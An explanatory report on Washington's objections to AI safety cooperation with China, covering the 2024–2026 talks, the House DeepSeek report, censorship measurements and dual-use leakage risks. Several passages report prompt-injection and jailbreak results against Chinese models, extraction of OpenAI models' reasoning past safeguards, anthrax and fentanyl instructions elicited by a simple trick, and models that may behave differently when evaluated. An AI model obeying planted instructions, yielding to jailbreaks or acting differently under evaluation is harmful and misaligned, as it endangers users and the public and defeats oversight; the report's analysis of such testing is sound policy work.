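# US congressional and national-security arguments against AI safety standards cooperation with China

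## What AI safety cooperation with China is on the table, and who in Washington objects?

AI safety cooperation between the United States and China means any arrangement between the two governments meant to keep advanced AI models from causing serious harm, whether a terrorist misuses a model or the model acts in ways nobody intended. Officials have discussed it on and off since 2024. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to warn each other of serious AI incidents, and in November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected them to compare how they test models before release.

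Critics in Washington argue that working with Beijing on AI safety would make Chinese censorship look respectable or pass useful knowledge to a rival. They also fear that cooperation could weaken US export controls, which restrict the sale of advanced chips, chipmaking tools and related technology to China. Beijing wants those controls loosened.

### Four levels of cooperation

Cooperation can take forms that require very different things of the two governments. The least demanding is an incident channel, a direct line that each government uses to tell the other about a serious AI incident. A government that uses the line has to admit that something went wrong, but it doesn't have to show how its models work.

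Exchanging test methods requires disclosing more. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. A good test for a dangerous skill, such as helping with a biological weapon, contains some knowledge of what the skill involves.

Common safety standards would commit both governments to the same rules or methods for building, testing or releasing models, so they would have to agree on what "safe" means. Chinese officials often treat content control, the requirement that AI output stay within political limits, as part of AI safety or security.

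Binding limits are the most demanding form of cooperation, because each side needs a way to check that the other is complying. *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, a Geopolitechs newsletter piece by a participant in unofficial expert exchanges between the two countries, explains that checking a leading model thoroughly requires access to its training data, code and weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). China would probably refuse that access, which would make its compliance hard to verify.

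By early December 2026, the United States and China had publicly agreed in principle on warning. They had also publicly agreed on two declarations about military AI, neither of which has a known means of verification.

| Event | What happened | Level reached |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | Officials exchanged views | None |
| Lima, November 2024 | The presidents affirmed human control over the use of nuclear weapons | A declared limit, without verification |
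| Beijing, May 2026 | The presidents agreed to open an AI dialogue | None |
| New York, 20 September 2026 | Officials discussed AI; Washington proposed incident notices | Warning, as a proposal |
| Washington, 23–25 September 2026 | The governments agreed on a dialogue and an incident channel | Warning, in principle |
| Bessent's speech, 10 November 2026 | Bessent said he expected an exchange of testing practices | Exchanging test methods, as one side's expectation |
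| Shenzhen, 19 November 2026 | The presidents agreed, by Bessent's account, to keep humans involved in military AI decisions | A declared limit, without verification |

### From Geneva to Shenzhen

The Geneva talks of May 2024, held under President Joe Biden, stalled because the two delegations wanted to discuss different things. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank, the United States brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks in detail, while China brought foreign-policy experts who wanted export controls lifted. Geopolitechs gives a similar account and adds that American worries included China's misuse of AI. In an interview published in *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, later said that Chinese officials "naturally view" American proposals to limit a technology as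 a trap. A few months after Geneva, the United States gathered the world's AI safety institutes in San Francisco and did not invite China.

One agreement followed in Lima in November 2024, when Biden and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Sullivan called this "a breaking of the seal" and urged the incoming Trump team to take up the dialogue, but the team showed little interest for more than a year.

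Geopolitechs credits the change of mood in spring 2026 largely to Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic that could find software weaknesses and quickly turn them into working attacks. If Chinese companies were some months from building something similar, American restraint alone would not keep such tools from criminals. President Donald Trump visited Beijing on 13–15 May, and he and Xi Jinping agreed to set up an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, from the newsletter AI Safety in China, described the agreement as a promise to end a two-year freeze.

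In CNBC's *U.S. can hold AI talks with China* (2026), Bessent said the two countries could discuss AI safety because the United States was "in the lead". Geopolitechs reports that some Chinese observers believe nearly the opposite, that Washington seeks guardrails when its lead is narrow and turns to pressure when its lead is wide. Estimates that spring put Chinese models roughly six to twelve months behind, which is consistent with both views.

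Officials first took up the subject in New York on 20 September, during trade talks. Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, met a delegation under Vice-Premier He Lifeng, and the two teams "also held dialogues on AI-related issues", according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Bessent said that the United States had proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that affect national security. The setting matters to the later argument about chips because the officials discussing safety were also negotiating tariffs, and Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, listed looser chip controls among Xi's main requests for that week.

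Trump's public statements were less favorable to cooperation than Bessent's diplomacy. On the morning of the Washington summit, 24 September, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the Department of Justice). The White House nonetheless announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" the following night, using the administration's new name for AI, along with a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, confirmed both in its bulletin *Urgent* (2026). Neither government has published a definition of an incident. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is also unclear what notice each would owe the other.

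Bessent went further in a speech in New York on 10 November, saying the two sides expected "to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". Reuters reported the remarks, which appear in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This is the most ambitious item an American official has put forward in the 2026 talks, but it stops well short of a common standard, because the two governments can compare how they test a model and still disagree about which results should block its release.

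The presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips. Trump rejected global AI regulation there, while Xi called for cooperation on safety and for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026).

Some coverage said the summit produced an agreement on "minimum guardrails". BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) traces the phrase to Trump's NBC interview, in which he also said "we didn't get into the definition". The phrase does not appear in the Reuters report of Bessent's account of the summit. It is safer to treat it as Trump's description of a conversation than as the text of an agreement.

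Bessent was more specific the next day, in remarks that Reuters reported and AsiaOne carried in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, but in the next sentence spoke only of "major" military actions. The first wording would cover a drone choosing a single target, but the second might not. Neither side has explained how the understanding would work, according to the headline of Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

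Whether the new dialogue has formally met depends on which meetings count. China's commerce ministry called the September talks in New York the "first dialogue" on AI under the trade mechanism, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) in the state-run Global Times. The White House and Xinhua then said a further round would take place in or before November. Bessent had said the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue, and the presidents discussed AI there. But the Reuters report on the outcome doesn't describe a separate session of officials or an exchange of testing practices, so the November round remains unconfirmed. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

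### The Select Committee and the body that tests models

Much of the congressional scrutiny of Chinese AI comes from the House select committee on strategic competition with the Chinese Communist Party (the Select Committee). Large majorities of both parties voted to create it in January 2023. It can investigate, hold hearings, issue subpoenas and recommend policy. It cannot advance legislation, so members who want to turn its recommendations into law must go through other committees.

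John Moolenaar, the Michigan Republican who chairs the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, and Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois, its senior Democrat at the time, wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on 23 May 2025. They wanted the US AI Safety Institute to focus on China. The Biden administration had set up the institute inside the Commerce Department to test advanced models and develop guidance on their risks.

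They asked it to assess the capabilities and vulnerabilities of the most advanced Chinese models and compare them with American ones. They also wanted it to help companies prevent theft of their technology and to prepare for changes in the competition. The press release from the House China Committee (2025), as the Select Committee also calls itself, cites the committee's investigation of the Chinese company DeepSeek as grounds for concern and sets the goal of "enduring U.S. dominance in frontier AI development".

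Less than two weeks later, in June 2025, Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Its duties include making voluntary testing agreements with American developers and evaluating American and adversary systems. Lutnick also told it to guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. These duties clearly overlap with the letter's requests, but the letter came too soon before the change to be credited with it. CAISI has since done the kind of work the letter requested. Geopolitechs reports that it judged DeepSeek's V4 model to be around eight months behind the best American models.

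None of the letter's four requests concerns talks with China, but the letter is indirectly relevant to them. CAISI would be the obvious American partner in any exchange of test methods, and the Select Committee wanted CAISI's testers to study China as a competitor. CAISI could do both jobs, but Chinese experts already worry that joint evaluations could be a cover for gathering intelligence on their companies. Giving CAISI an explicit mission to assess Chinese models would do little to ease that worry.

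The House that convenes in January 2027 will decide whether to renew the Select Committee, and its majority will choose the chair. A change in the majority party might not soften the committee's line on Chinese AI, since a Republican and a Democrat both signed the 2025 letter.

### Three kinds of objector

The Geneva meeting is the best evidence for people who oppose any talks. If Chinese negotiators treat a safety meeting as a route to chips, the United States gives Beijing a platform and gets little in return. The Carnegie Endowment notes that former US officials are among the sceptics of official dialogue. It calls the scepticism "appropriate" but favours limited engagement. Doubting what talks can achieve is a weaker position than demanding that they be called off, but the two are easy to confuse because both sound hawkish.

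Others accept talks but no commitments. The clearest example is Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. In a post after the September summit, he endorsed "diplomacy and dialogue" but warned that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Trump's statements in September and November take a similar position. On this view, an incident channel is acceptable and an exchange of test methods may be, because neither restricts what an American company may build, as common standards and binding limits would.

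A third group mainly defends export controls. Its members accept talks about safety as long as the talks exclude chips. They particularly worry about "chips for safety", a bargain in which the United States would ease chip controls in return for Chinese safety commitments. The Carnegie Endowment supports limited dialogue but argues for rejecting any such deal in 2026, as in 2024. The administration's actions in November were also consistent with this position, since it tightened the chip rules and went to Shenzhen in the same week.

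Placing members of Congress in these groups takes more guesswork, because their opposition to the 2026 dialogue is mostly inferred from their positions on related subjects. The Select Committee's 2025 letter and its DeepSeek report deal with Chinese models and the theft of technology, and members' chip bills deal with hardware. None of these addresses the dialogue, and a member who votes for tighter chip rules may still want a working incident channel. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who caucuses with the Democrats, has shown support for cooperation more directly, by publicly inviting two Chinese scholars, Xue Lan and Zeng Yi, to discuss AI safety and cooperation between the two countries.

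Congress affects the talks even when its members say nothing about them. Geopolitechs reports that Chinese analysts doubt any American commitment would outlast a political change in Washington. Some fear that Congress or a later administration could use an arrangement China had accepted in good faith as evidence that China was failing to comply.

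## What did the House DeepSeek report find, and would shared standards legitimize Chinese censorship?

On 16 April 2025 the House Select Committee on China published "DeepSeek Unmasked", a report on the Chinese company whose chatbot had reached the top of the US App Store that January. The report found that DeepSeek sends Americans' data to China, censors answers to suit the Chinese Communist Party, very probably copied American models, and appears to run on restricted Nvidia chips. The censorship finding is the most relevant to the worry that a shared standard would legitimize Chinese content control.

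The report's findings don't apply equally to the two ways of using DeepSeek's R1 model. People who use the company's app or website send their questions to its servers. Anyone can also download the model's weights and run it on their own machines, in which case DeepSeek doesn't receive their questions. When the report appeared, Gizmodo pointed out that companies can host R1 on American servers.

### User data

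The data finding is well documented, but it applies only to the app and website. DeepSeek collects chat histories, device details and typing patterns and sends them to China, according to its own privacy policy. Chinese law can compel the company to give such data to the authorities. The committee also cited researchers who found that the app sends much of its data without proper encryption, which would expose users to eavesdroppers from any country.

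The evidence is thinner on China Mobile, a state-owned carrier that the Pentagon lists as a Chinese military company. Researchers at the security firm Feroot found code in DeepSeek's web login page that links to the carrier. The committee conceded that "the extent of data transmission remains unconfirmed", yet a few paragraphs later it called the website and app a "direct channel for foreign intelligence gathering". It had shown that Chinese agencies could obtain the data, but not that they had done so.

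### The 85% figure

The committee wrote that DeepSeek's chatbot alters or suppresses its answers on politically sensitive topics in 85% of cases. It cited a January 2025 blog post, *1,156 Questions Censored by DeepSeek*, by Ian Webster, co-founder of the software-testing company Promptfoo. The post describes a list of 1,360 prompts, with about 20 on each topic that the Party was likely to censor. Webster wrote some of the questions himself and generated the rest synthetically.

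Webster noticed that R1's canned political replies lacked the written reasoning that normally precedes its answers, so he counted every reply without reasoning as a refusal. By that count, R1 refused 1,156 prompts, or exactly 85%. He found that the remaining prompts were generally not specific enough to China.

One of Webster's prompts asked R1 to "detail how to bypass local media restrictions to broadcast pro-independence messages in Taipei". Another asked for clandestine ways to fund independence protests inside Tibet. These are requests for help with covert political action, and a cautious model might refuse some of them regardless of the country involved. Webster did not run the same test on any American model in that post, so the post doesn't show how much of the 85% is specific to DeepSeek.

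The figure isn't very stable either. Ars Technica retried some of the prompts, in an article reposted as Kowatek's *The questions the Chinese government doesn’t want DeepSeek AI to answer*, and got a detailed answer to a question about violating China's military security. Webster had received a canned refusal to the same question.

Webster reached R1 through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to model hosts, so his result describes the model, not the chatbot app. The app adds another layer of censorship. Fortune (2025) reported that it began typing an answer about the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre, then deleted the text and suggested talking about something else. Someone who runs the downloaded model avoids that filter but still gets any refusals DeepSeek trained into the weights.

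The committee's Republican majority then overstated the 85% figure. In its press release, House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025), the majority claimed that "more than 85% of DeepSeek's responses" are manipulated. The release omits the limit to sensitive topics, so a score on a list designed to provoke censorship becomes a claim about everything the chatbot writes. The Democrats' release leaves the figure out. DeepSeek does censor its responses, as Chinese law requires, but the 85% figure is a poor measure of how often an ordinary user would encounter censorship.

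### Distillation and chips

In its third finding, the committee judged it "highly likely" that DeepSeek had distilled American models, meaning that it trained its own models on their outputs to acquire some of their abilities. The committee's main evidence is a letter from OpenAI, which reported that its staff had found DeepSeek employees getting around safeguards to extract the reasoning of OpenAI's models. OpenAI also reported that DeepSeek had used those models to grade answers and filter training data, and that R1's phrasing resembled theirs.

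OpenAI could see this activity because the accounts were on its own service. But it competes with DeepSeek, and its letter remains in the committee's files, with no logs that outsiders could check. The report's summary calls the conduct "unlawful", but the body mostly documents a breach of OpenAI's terms of use, which may or may not be a crime.

The Democrats' press release, House Select Committee on China's *Krishnamoorthi, Moolenaar Release Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025), says the model "was likely trained using material unlawfully obtained" from American models. The Republicans' release omits the important qualifier "likely" and says the model "was trained" that way. The Democratic wording is closer to the report that both parties had signed. Accusations of distillation spread to other Chinese developers in 2026.

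The committee based its chip finding on an estimate by the analytics firm SemiAnalysis that DeepSeek had access to at least 60,000 Nvidia chips: 30,000 H20s and 10,000 each of the A100, H800 and H100. The estimate includes chips that Nvidia had sold lawfully in China. The committee was still recommending export controls on the H20, which makes up half the total. DeepSeek did not necessarily break the law to get the chips that were under restriction in April 2025.

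The evidence of smuggling is suggestive. The committee wrote that Singapore had charged three people over the illegal export of Nvidia chips to DeepSeek. But according to the Reuters headline in the committee's footnote, the charge was fraud, and the media linked the case to Nvidia chips. The committee also noted that Singapore accounted for a large share of Nvidia's sales but less than 2% of its revenue by shipment. Smuggling could explain that gap, but so could multinational companies ordering through Singapore offices. Claims Journal (2025) reported that the committee pressed Nvidia for information about its sales, which suggests the committee did not consider the matter settled.

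### What the committee recommended

Most of the recommendations concern export controls. The committee wanted more money for the Commerce Department's enforcement bureau, wider restrictions on chips and chipmaking tools, and controls on remote access to American computing hardware. It also proposed rewards for whistleblowers, reports on who ends up with the chips, closer scrutiny of places such as Singapore, and technology in the chips that verifies their location. Separately, it recommended that federal agencies stop buying Chinese AI models or using them on government devices.

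A second group of recommendations is meant to keep the United States from being surprised by Chinese progress. Security agencies would monitor China's work toward artificial general intelligence, include AI in war planning and prepare for crises arising from the competition. The committee also wanted the Pentagon official responsible for technology security to have a higher rank and more influence over export control decisions.

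Two of the report's recommendations concern standards or testing, and both are domestic. One would have a federal agency write security standards that help leading developers resist distillation and theft. The other would have agencies work with American companies on common benchmarks and evaluate advanced models "for safety and security". None of the recommendations addresses talks with China. A reader can reasonably infer that the committee would distrust a Chinese partner, but the report does not argue against safety cooperation.

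### What later tests and investigations found

That September, CAISI, the testing body within the Commerce Department's standards institute, NIST, produced better evidence with a test that, unlike Webster's, had a control group. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* describes a comparison of three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks.

The biggest differences were in security. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their work. The same model answered 94% of plainly malicious requests that used a common jailbreak (wording meant to get past a model's safeguards), compared with 8% for the American models.

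DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many misleading Party narratives as the American ones did. Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* reports that this part of the evaluation used 190 open-ended questions. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that the V3.1 model matched misleading Party points in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, compared with 2 to 3% for the American models. These figures measure something different from Webster's refusals, so they don't refute the 85%, but they suggest that the effect on an English-speaking user is much smaller than the majority's press release implied.

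The evaluation had a political side. Lutnick announced it with the words "American AI dominates". A former official who led the State Department's AI diplomacy wrote in Just Security that CAISI had tested R1 within a week of its release, and that the results then stayed internal for months. Congress was relying on a blog post for its censorship figure while the government's own tests of the same model were unpublished.

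CAISI reported in December 2025 that Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, agreed with about 26% of Party talking points in Chinese but 7% in English. In *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, Ozerov (2026) put hundreds of political questions to Chinese and other models for the testing company Vals AI. DeepSeek's newest model still refused often, but most other recent Chinese models rarely did, and their bias showed up more often as agreement with official positions. Some were openly critical of China, and one began its answer with "Yes" when asked whether China violates human rights. A method that counts only refusals, as Webster's did, would miss most of the bias in these newer models.

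Downloading a model does not remove this bias. The Swedish Psychological Defence Agency's *Guided Intelligence* describes developers who struggled to remove official "information guidance" from Chinese models they had built on. Ozerov found that some modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen models were less biased toward Beijing, though the original bias could still appear.

The Select Committee turned to downloaded models in November 2026. Its joint report with the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) was based on an investigation of three American companies that use Chinese models: Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the Cursor coding tool. The committees found that Chinese models were widespread in the American economy and hard to track, and that businesses chose them for their price, flexibility and performance close to that of the leading models. They also concluded that much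 of China's progress depended on abilities extracted from American models, and that Beijing was giving models away to make other countries dependent on them.

Two Republican chairmen, John Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, released this report, whereas the 2025 report had a Democratic co-sponsor. It also narrows the earlier finding on user data. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), Airbnb runs customized Qwen models on servers in the United States, and the committees accepted that this substantially reduces the risk of sending user data directly to China. Airbnb and DoorDash told investigators that they had no commercial agreements with Chinese developers and had not paid any. Their exposure comes instead from dependence on the models. DoorDash estimated that it would need six months to replace one embedded model.

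The committees grouped their recommendations under five headings: building an American alternative, tracking what is in use, sharing threat information, punishing illicit extraction, and setting rules with allies. These headings give more attention to standards than the 2025 report did, but the only foreign partners they name are allies. The committees also warned that Chinese models can behave differently "in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". If they are right, passing a shared test would still leave some doubt about whether a Chinese model is safe.

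### How a shared standard could endorse censorship

The argument that shared standards would legitimize Chinese censorship builds on this evidence. Chinese rules treat political content as a safety issue, and a shared standard would have to define "safe". If the US signed a definition that China could interpret in its own way, it might lend American authority to Chinese censorship and help China promote its interpretation in international standards bodies.

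The first step of the argument is sound, because China's main rule for public chatbots, the Interim Measures for generative AI services of July 2023, requires providers to uphold "core socialist values". The table shows where the Measures cover politics and where they cover the dangers that American safety researchers worry about most.

| Danger | Treatment in the Interim Measures |
|---|---|
| Political content | Article 4 bans content that incites subversion, harms the country's image or undermines national unity. Article 17 requires a security assessment for services that can sway public opinion or mobilize people. |
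| Cyber risks | Article 7 tells providers to follow existing cybersecurity and data laws when they handle training data. |
| Biological weapons | No article mentions them. |
| Loss of human control | No article mentions it. |

Language adds to the difficulty. Translators at CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, note that the Chinese word *ānquán* can mean either "safety" or "security". Two delegations could sign the same sentence about *ānquán* and understand differently what they had promised.

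The second step is weaker, because governments can agree on a test without agreeing on what "safe" means in general. The argument works best against a broad standard that lists principles for trustworthy AI. It applies much less to an agreed method for measuring whether a model can break into a computer network.

As for the third step, China already has several channels for spreading its rules. The China Media Project, which researches Chinese media and political language, lists Chinese AI initiatives at the United Nations, in the BRICS group of emerging economies and with Southeast Asian governments, along with a proposed World AI Cooperation Organization based in Shanghai. It also found an official commentary on a new Chinese safety framework that borrows phrases common among safety researchers abroad. According to the commentary, the framework would win foreign trust and so lay "the foundation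 for Chinese AI to expand globally".

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 raises a similar concern in a section on countering Chinese influence in international governance bodies. It objects that Chinese companies have tried to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance, and it tells the State and Commerce departments to use the US position in those bodies to promote American values and oppose authoritarian influence. The plan calls for competing inside standards bodies and doesn't rule out a bilateral agreement with Beijing, so using it as an argument against such an agreement requires a further inference.

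Alex Colville, a researcher at the China Media Project, comes closer to the full argument, but was answering scientists who wanted other countries to follow China's lead on AI governance. Colville objects to China leading international cooperation, but calls such cooperation "a must" and wants China to take part.

### Can a standard stay with physical and cyber dangers?

The obvious reply to the legitimacy argument is that a standard can cover physical and cyber dangers and leave speech out. Both governments presumably want to stop chatbots from helping people grow anthrax, even if they disagree about what chatbots should say about Taiwan.

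Safety standards can't be separated from censorship if negotiators begin with the Chinese text. The item in Article 4 that bans inciting subversion also bans promoting terrorism, violence and obscenity, so an American official who endorsed it for the terrorism clause would be endorsing the rest too. The text has no clause on biological weapons or loss of control that negotiators could adopt.

Limiting cooperation to cybersecurity standards would not reliably keep politics out either. China's national standard for chatbots, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), is subtitled "Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services" and comes from the country's cybersecurity standards committee. Its predecessor, available in English as AGORA's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)*,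 groups its requirements under training data, the model itself and the provider's safety measures. Those headings follow the stages of running a service, so a negotiator could not pick one and be sure it excluded political requirements.

Safety testing is much easier to keep separate from censorship when the two sides name a specific danger and test for it. American testers have mixed the two subjects as well, since CAISI's September 2025 evaluation covered Party narratives alongside hacking and jailbreaks. CAISI's recent work is a good model for keeping them apart. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers general ability, hacking, resistance to hijacking and safeguards against misuse, and has no section on censorship. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) is narrower still. It tested the Chinese model on a simulated 32-step attack on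 a corporate network, which can be scored without any political judgment. The model completed 17 steps on average, while the strongest American models reached 28.5.

Biology requires slightly more judgment, because someone has to decide which questions are dangerous, but a narrow standard might do the most good there. GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions much more often than American models did, though less often than other Chinese models. Colville used an old and simple trick to get instructions for producing anthrax and fentanyl from both DeepSeek and Qwen. China's close supervision of political speech had not fixed this weakness. A shared standard on biological misuse would cover safeguards that Chinese regulators had not secured from their own developers, so it is hard to describe as an endorsement of Chinese rules.

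The Chinese standard, however, governs companies that provide a service, whereas CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own machines. Users who host an open-weight model themselves can remove its safeguards. A standard that applied only to hosted chatbots would miss the models that worried the two House committees in 2026.

Even under a narrowly worded agreement, Chinese officials could present an American signature as proof that their whole system is responsible, including the parts Washington never discussed. The risk depends on the form of the agreement. A hotline for reporting incidents would give them little to promote, but a jointly named standard could be used to market Chinese models in third countries, even though no American official had approved the models' content rules.

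## Would cooperation leak capability or weaken export controls?

Even an agreement that didn't involve censorship could harm US interests. One worry is that American experts who explain how to make a model safe may also teach Chinese developers how to make one more capable. Another is that Beijing may demand advanced chips in exchange for safety promises. Keeping technical material out of the talks would reduce the first risk but not the second, which would need a separate remedy, such as taking chips off the agenda.

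### Why safety knowledge is dual-use

Dual-use knowledge can make a model safer, but also more capable or more dangerous. *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), a commentary from the American research organization RAND, explains how safety work can be dual-use.

Some safety techniques can also serve other purposes. Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly, so a developer can use it to teach a model American values or the Chinese Communist Party's ideology, depending on what the raters reward. Developers can also use a test of whether a model can help with cyberattacks to train a model to carry them out.

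Safety research can also produce unexpected insights. Mechanistic interpretability, the study of a model's inner workings, is meant to provide evidence that a model is safe, but in a few cases its discoveries have inspired more efficient model designs. Efficiency is especially valuable to Chinese developers because export controls limit their supply of advanced chips.

Sharing safety knowledge could be risky even if it only made models more reliable. RAND compares such knowledge to seatbelts and brakes, which can encourage people to drive faster. A Chinese military that trusted its AI more might put it into more weapons, where a slightly safer but still unreliable system could start a crisis.

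RAND compares AI safety cooperation with the sharing of permissive action links, locks that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. The United States shared this technology with the Soviet Union during the Cold War because an accidental or rogue Soviet launch would have endangered Americans too. RAND considers earlier contact between the two countries' experts an important reason for the success. The lack of such contact impeded cooperation with China and Pakistan, even though circumstances tended to favor sharing. American officials also feared that better control over its weapons would encourage Pakistan to keep them at higher readiness, which could increase the overall danger.

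The Soviet case is good evidence that a country can help a rival with safety during an arms race. But warhead locks were an easier case than AI because a lock doesn't make a warhead more powerful, whereas reinforcement learning from human feedback, a safety technique, is also part of what makes a chatbot useful.

RAND concluded that it might be safer to avoid technical subjects and discuss incident reporting, risk management and the "red lines" at which a model's abilities call for more caution. The United States might also learn from China, since all three of China's AI regulations at the time required some form of incident reporting. IAPS, an AI policy research group, lists similar topics for unofficial dialogues, such as lessons from each country's attempts at regulation.

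### What a rival would learn

The amount of leakage depends on what the two sides exchange. Suppose an American company discovers that its new model can break into a power grid's control systems without human help. An incident warning might reveal to Beijing that such a model exists and which equipment is exposed. Chinese officials would then know roughly how far American developers have got, which is of some use to a competitor, but they wouldn't learn how to build the model.

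A description of the test method would reveal more. American testers might explain that they build a simulated network, give the model a set of tools and count how many steps of an attack it completes. Their Chinese counterparts could then design a similar test, though they would have to write the tasks themselves. Governments already publish some information of this kind. The American and British testing institutes described the simulated 32-step attack they used to assess the Chinese model Kimi K3.

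The full test material would be far more useful. It would include the simulated network, the tasks, the scoring software and records of successful attacks. A developer could have a model attempt the tasks thousands of times and reward it for each success, a common way to train a skill. The detailed results would also show where American safeguards fail. A set of difficult biology questions with correct answers could help someone make a weapon. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) gives tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear abilities as an example of safety work that could leak sensitive security information to a partner.

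In the Carnegie Endowment essay *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, Singer (2026) favors limited dialogue in which the two sides could compare test methods without handing over sensitive material. They could discuss how to organize red teams, groups that deliberately try to make a model misbehave. They would not explain the prompts they use to draw out sensitive data, or share specialist knowledge in fields such as biology. American officials would work closely with leading AI companies to avoid revealing secrets by accident.

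Singer's proposal is more ambitious than RAND's, which mostly avoids technical subjects. The exchange of testing practices that Bessent said he expected in November 2026 sounds closer to Singer's version. Neither government has published what the exchange would contain. Its leakage risk could therefore be close to that of a public report or much higher.

### Leaks that need no talks

One reply to the leakage objection is that China can already read much of the relevant research. Developers have described reinforcement learning from human feedback in public papers for years, and American and Chinese researchers already work together on AI, including safety. China also has its own testing expertise. Singer notes that Shanghai AI Lab has developed evaluations for extreme risks, and that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, found the results similar to his company's.

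RAND accepts that Chinese researchers will probably discover most American technical secrets eventually, but argues that a lead of only a few months could still be important, particularly if AI progress speeds up. This is a good reason to protect unpublished techniques, but a weak reason to avoid discussing methods that anyone can look up.

Chinese companies have also obtained American capabilities without any diplomatic contact. The Select Committee held a hearing on the subject on 16 April 2026, a year after its DeepSeek report accused that company of distillation. *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology* (Mahmood, 2026) is testimony from the America First Policy Institute's director of AI policy. It cites figures from Anthropic, which had traced more than 16 million exchanges with its models to about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The Chinese developer MiniMax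 was responsible for more than 13 million of those exchanges.

Mahmood also described more traditional espionage. In January 2026 a federal jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing more than 2,000 pages of trade secrets about how Google runs its AI data centers.

Mahmood argued that distillation may explain why the best Chinese models have consistently trailed American ones by about seven months, since independent innovation would be unlikely to produce such a regular gap. This is fairly weak evidence, because companies that learn from the same published research but have fewer chips might also trail at a steady distance. Mahmood conceded that it is hard to estimate how much distillation speeds up Chinese AI.

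A week after the hearing, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused China in a memo of "industrial-scale campaigns" to steal AI models and promised to coordinate with American companies against them. The day before, the House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act in a package of export control bills. The House Select Committee on China describes both events in *Moolenaar Supports Trump Administration’s Actions to Stop China’s AI Theft* (2026). Kratsios still endorsed dialogue with China that September, so at least one senior official sees no contradiction between accusing Beijing of theft and talking to it about safety.

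Existing theft doesn't make further leakage harmless, and critics can reasonably object to opening another route, but it does help us judge how much risk cooperation would add. A company that can collect millions of answers from an American model would gain little from hearing how American testers organize a red team. It might gain much more from a complete set of attack tasks with automatic scoring.

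### Chips for safety

Export controls rest on the idea that a lead in compute, the processing power used to train and run models, leads to a lead in capability. More compute lets a developer train larger models, run more copies of them, and do more experiments, which Mahmood notes consume most of the compute at many leading developers. A company with fewer chips can try fewer ideas, so it tends to find the good ones later.

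Supporters of the controls expect that lead to bring wider advantages. At a Senate hearing in June 2026, Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, argued that the leading nation in AI would "command the high ground in military power", as Quaggin (2026) reported in *US lawmakers warn next revolution in AI race must be in America*. Someone who holds this view would see loosening chip controls as giving up a lot for a safety promise.

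Emily de la Bruyère and Nathan Picarsic, senior fellows at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, predicted in Force Distance Times' *Cooperate or Compete?* (2024) that Beijing would trade "purported cooperation on AI safety" for easier access to American technology and data. They also expected Beijing to help write agreements that made American AI less competitive, break them, and then demand more concessions in return for future compliance. They wanted China to earn cooperation before receiving it.

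The article's main technological precedent is nuclear power. In 2006 China agreed to put a reactor design from the American company Westinghouse at the core of its nuclear program. Over the next decade, according to the article, entities tied to the Chinese government stole Westinghouse's technical and design data, and by 2020 China had a state-owned competitor. The article also accuses Beijing of failing to enforce UN sanctions on North Korea that it had voted for.

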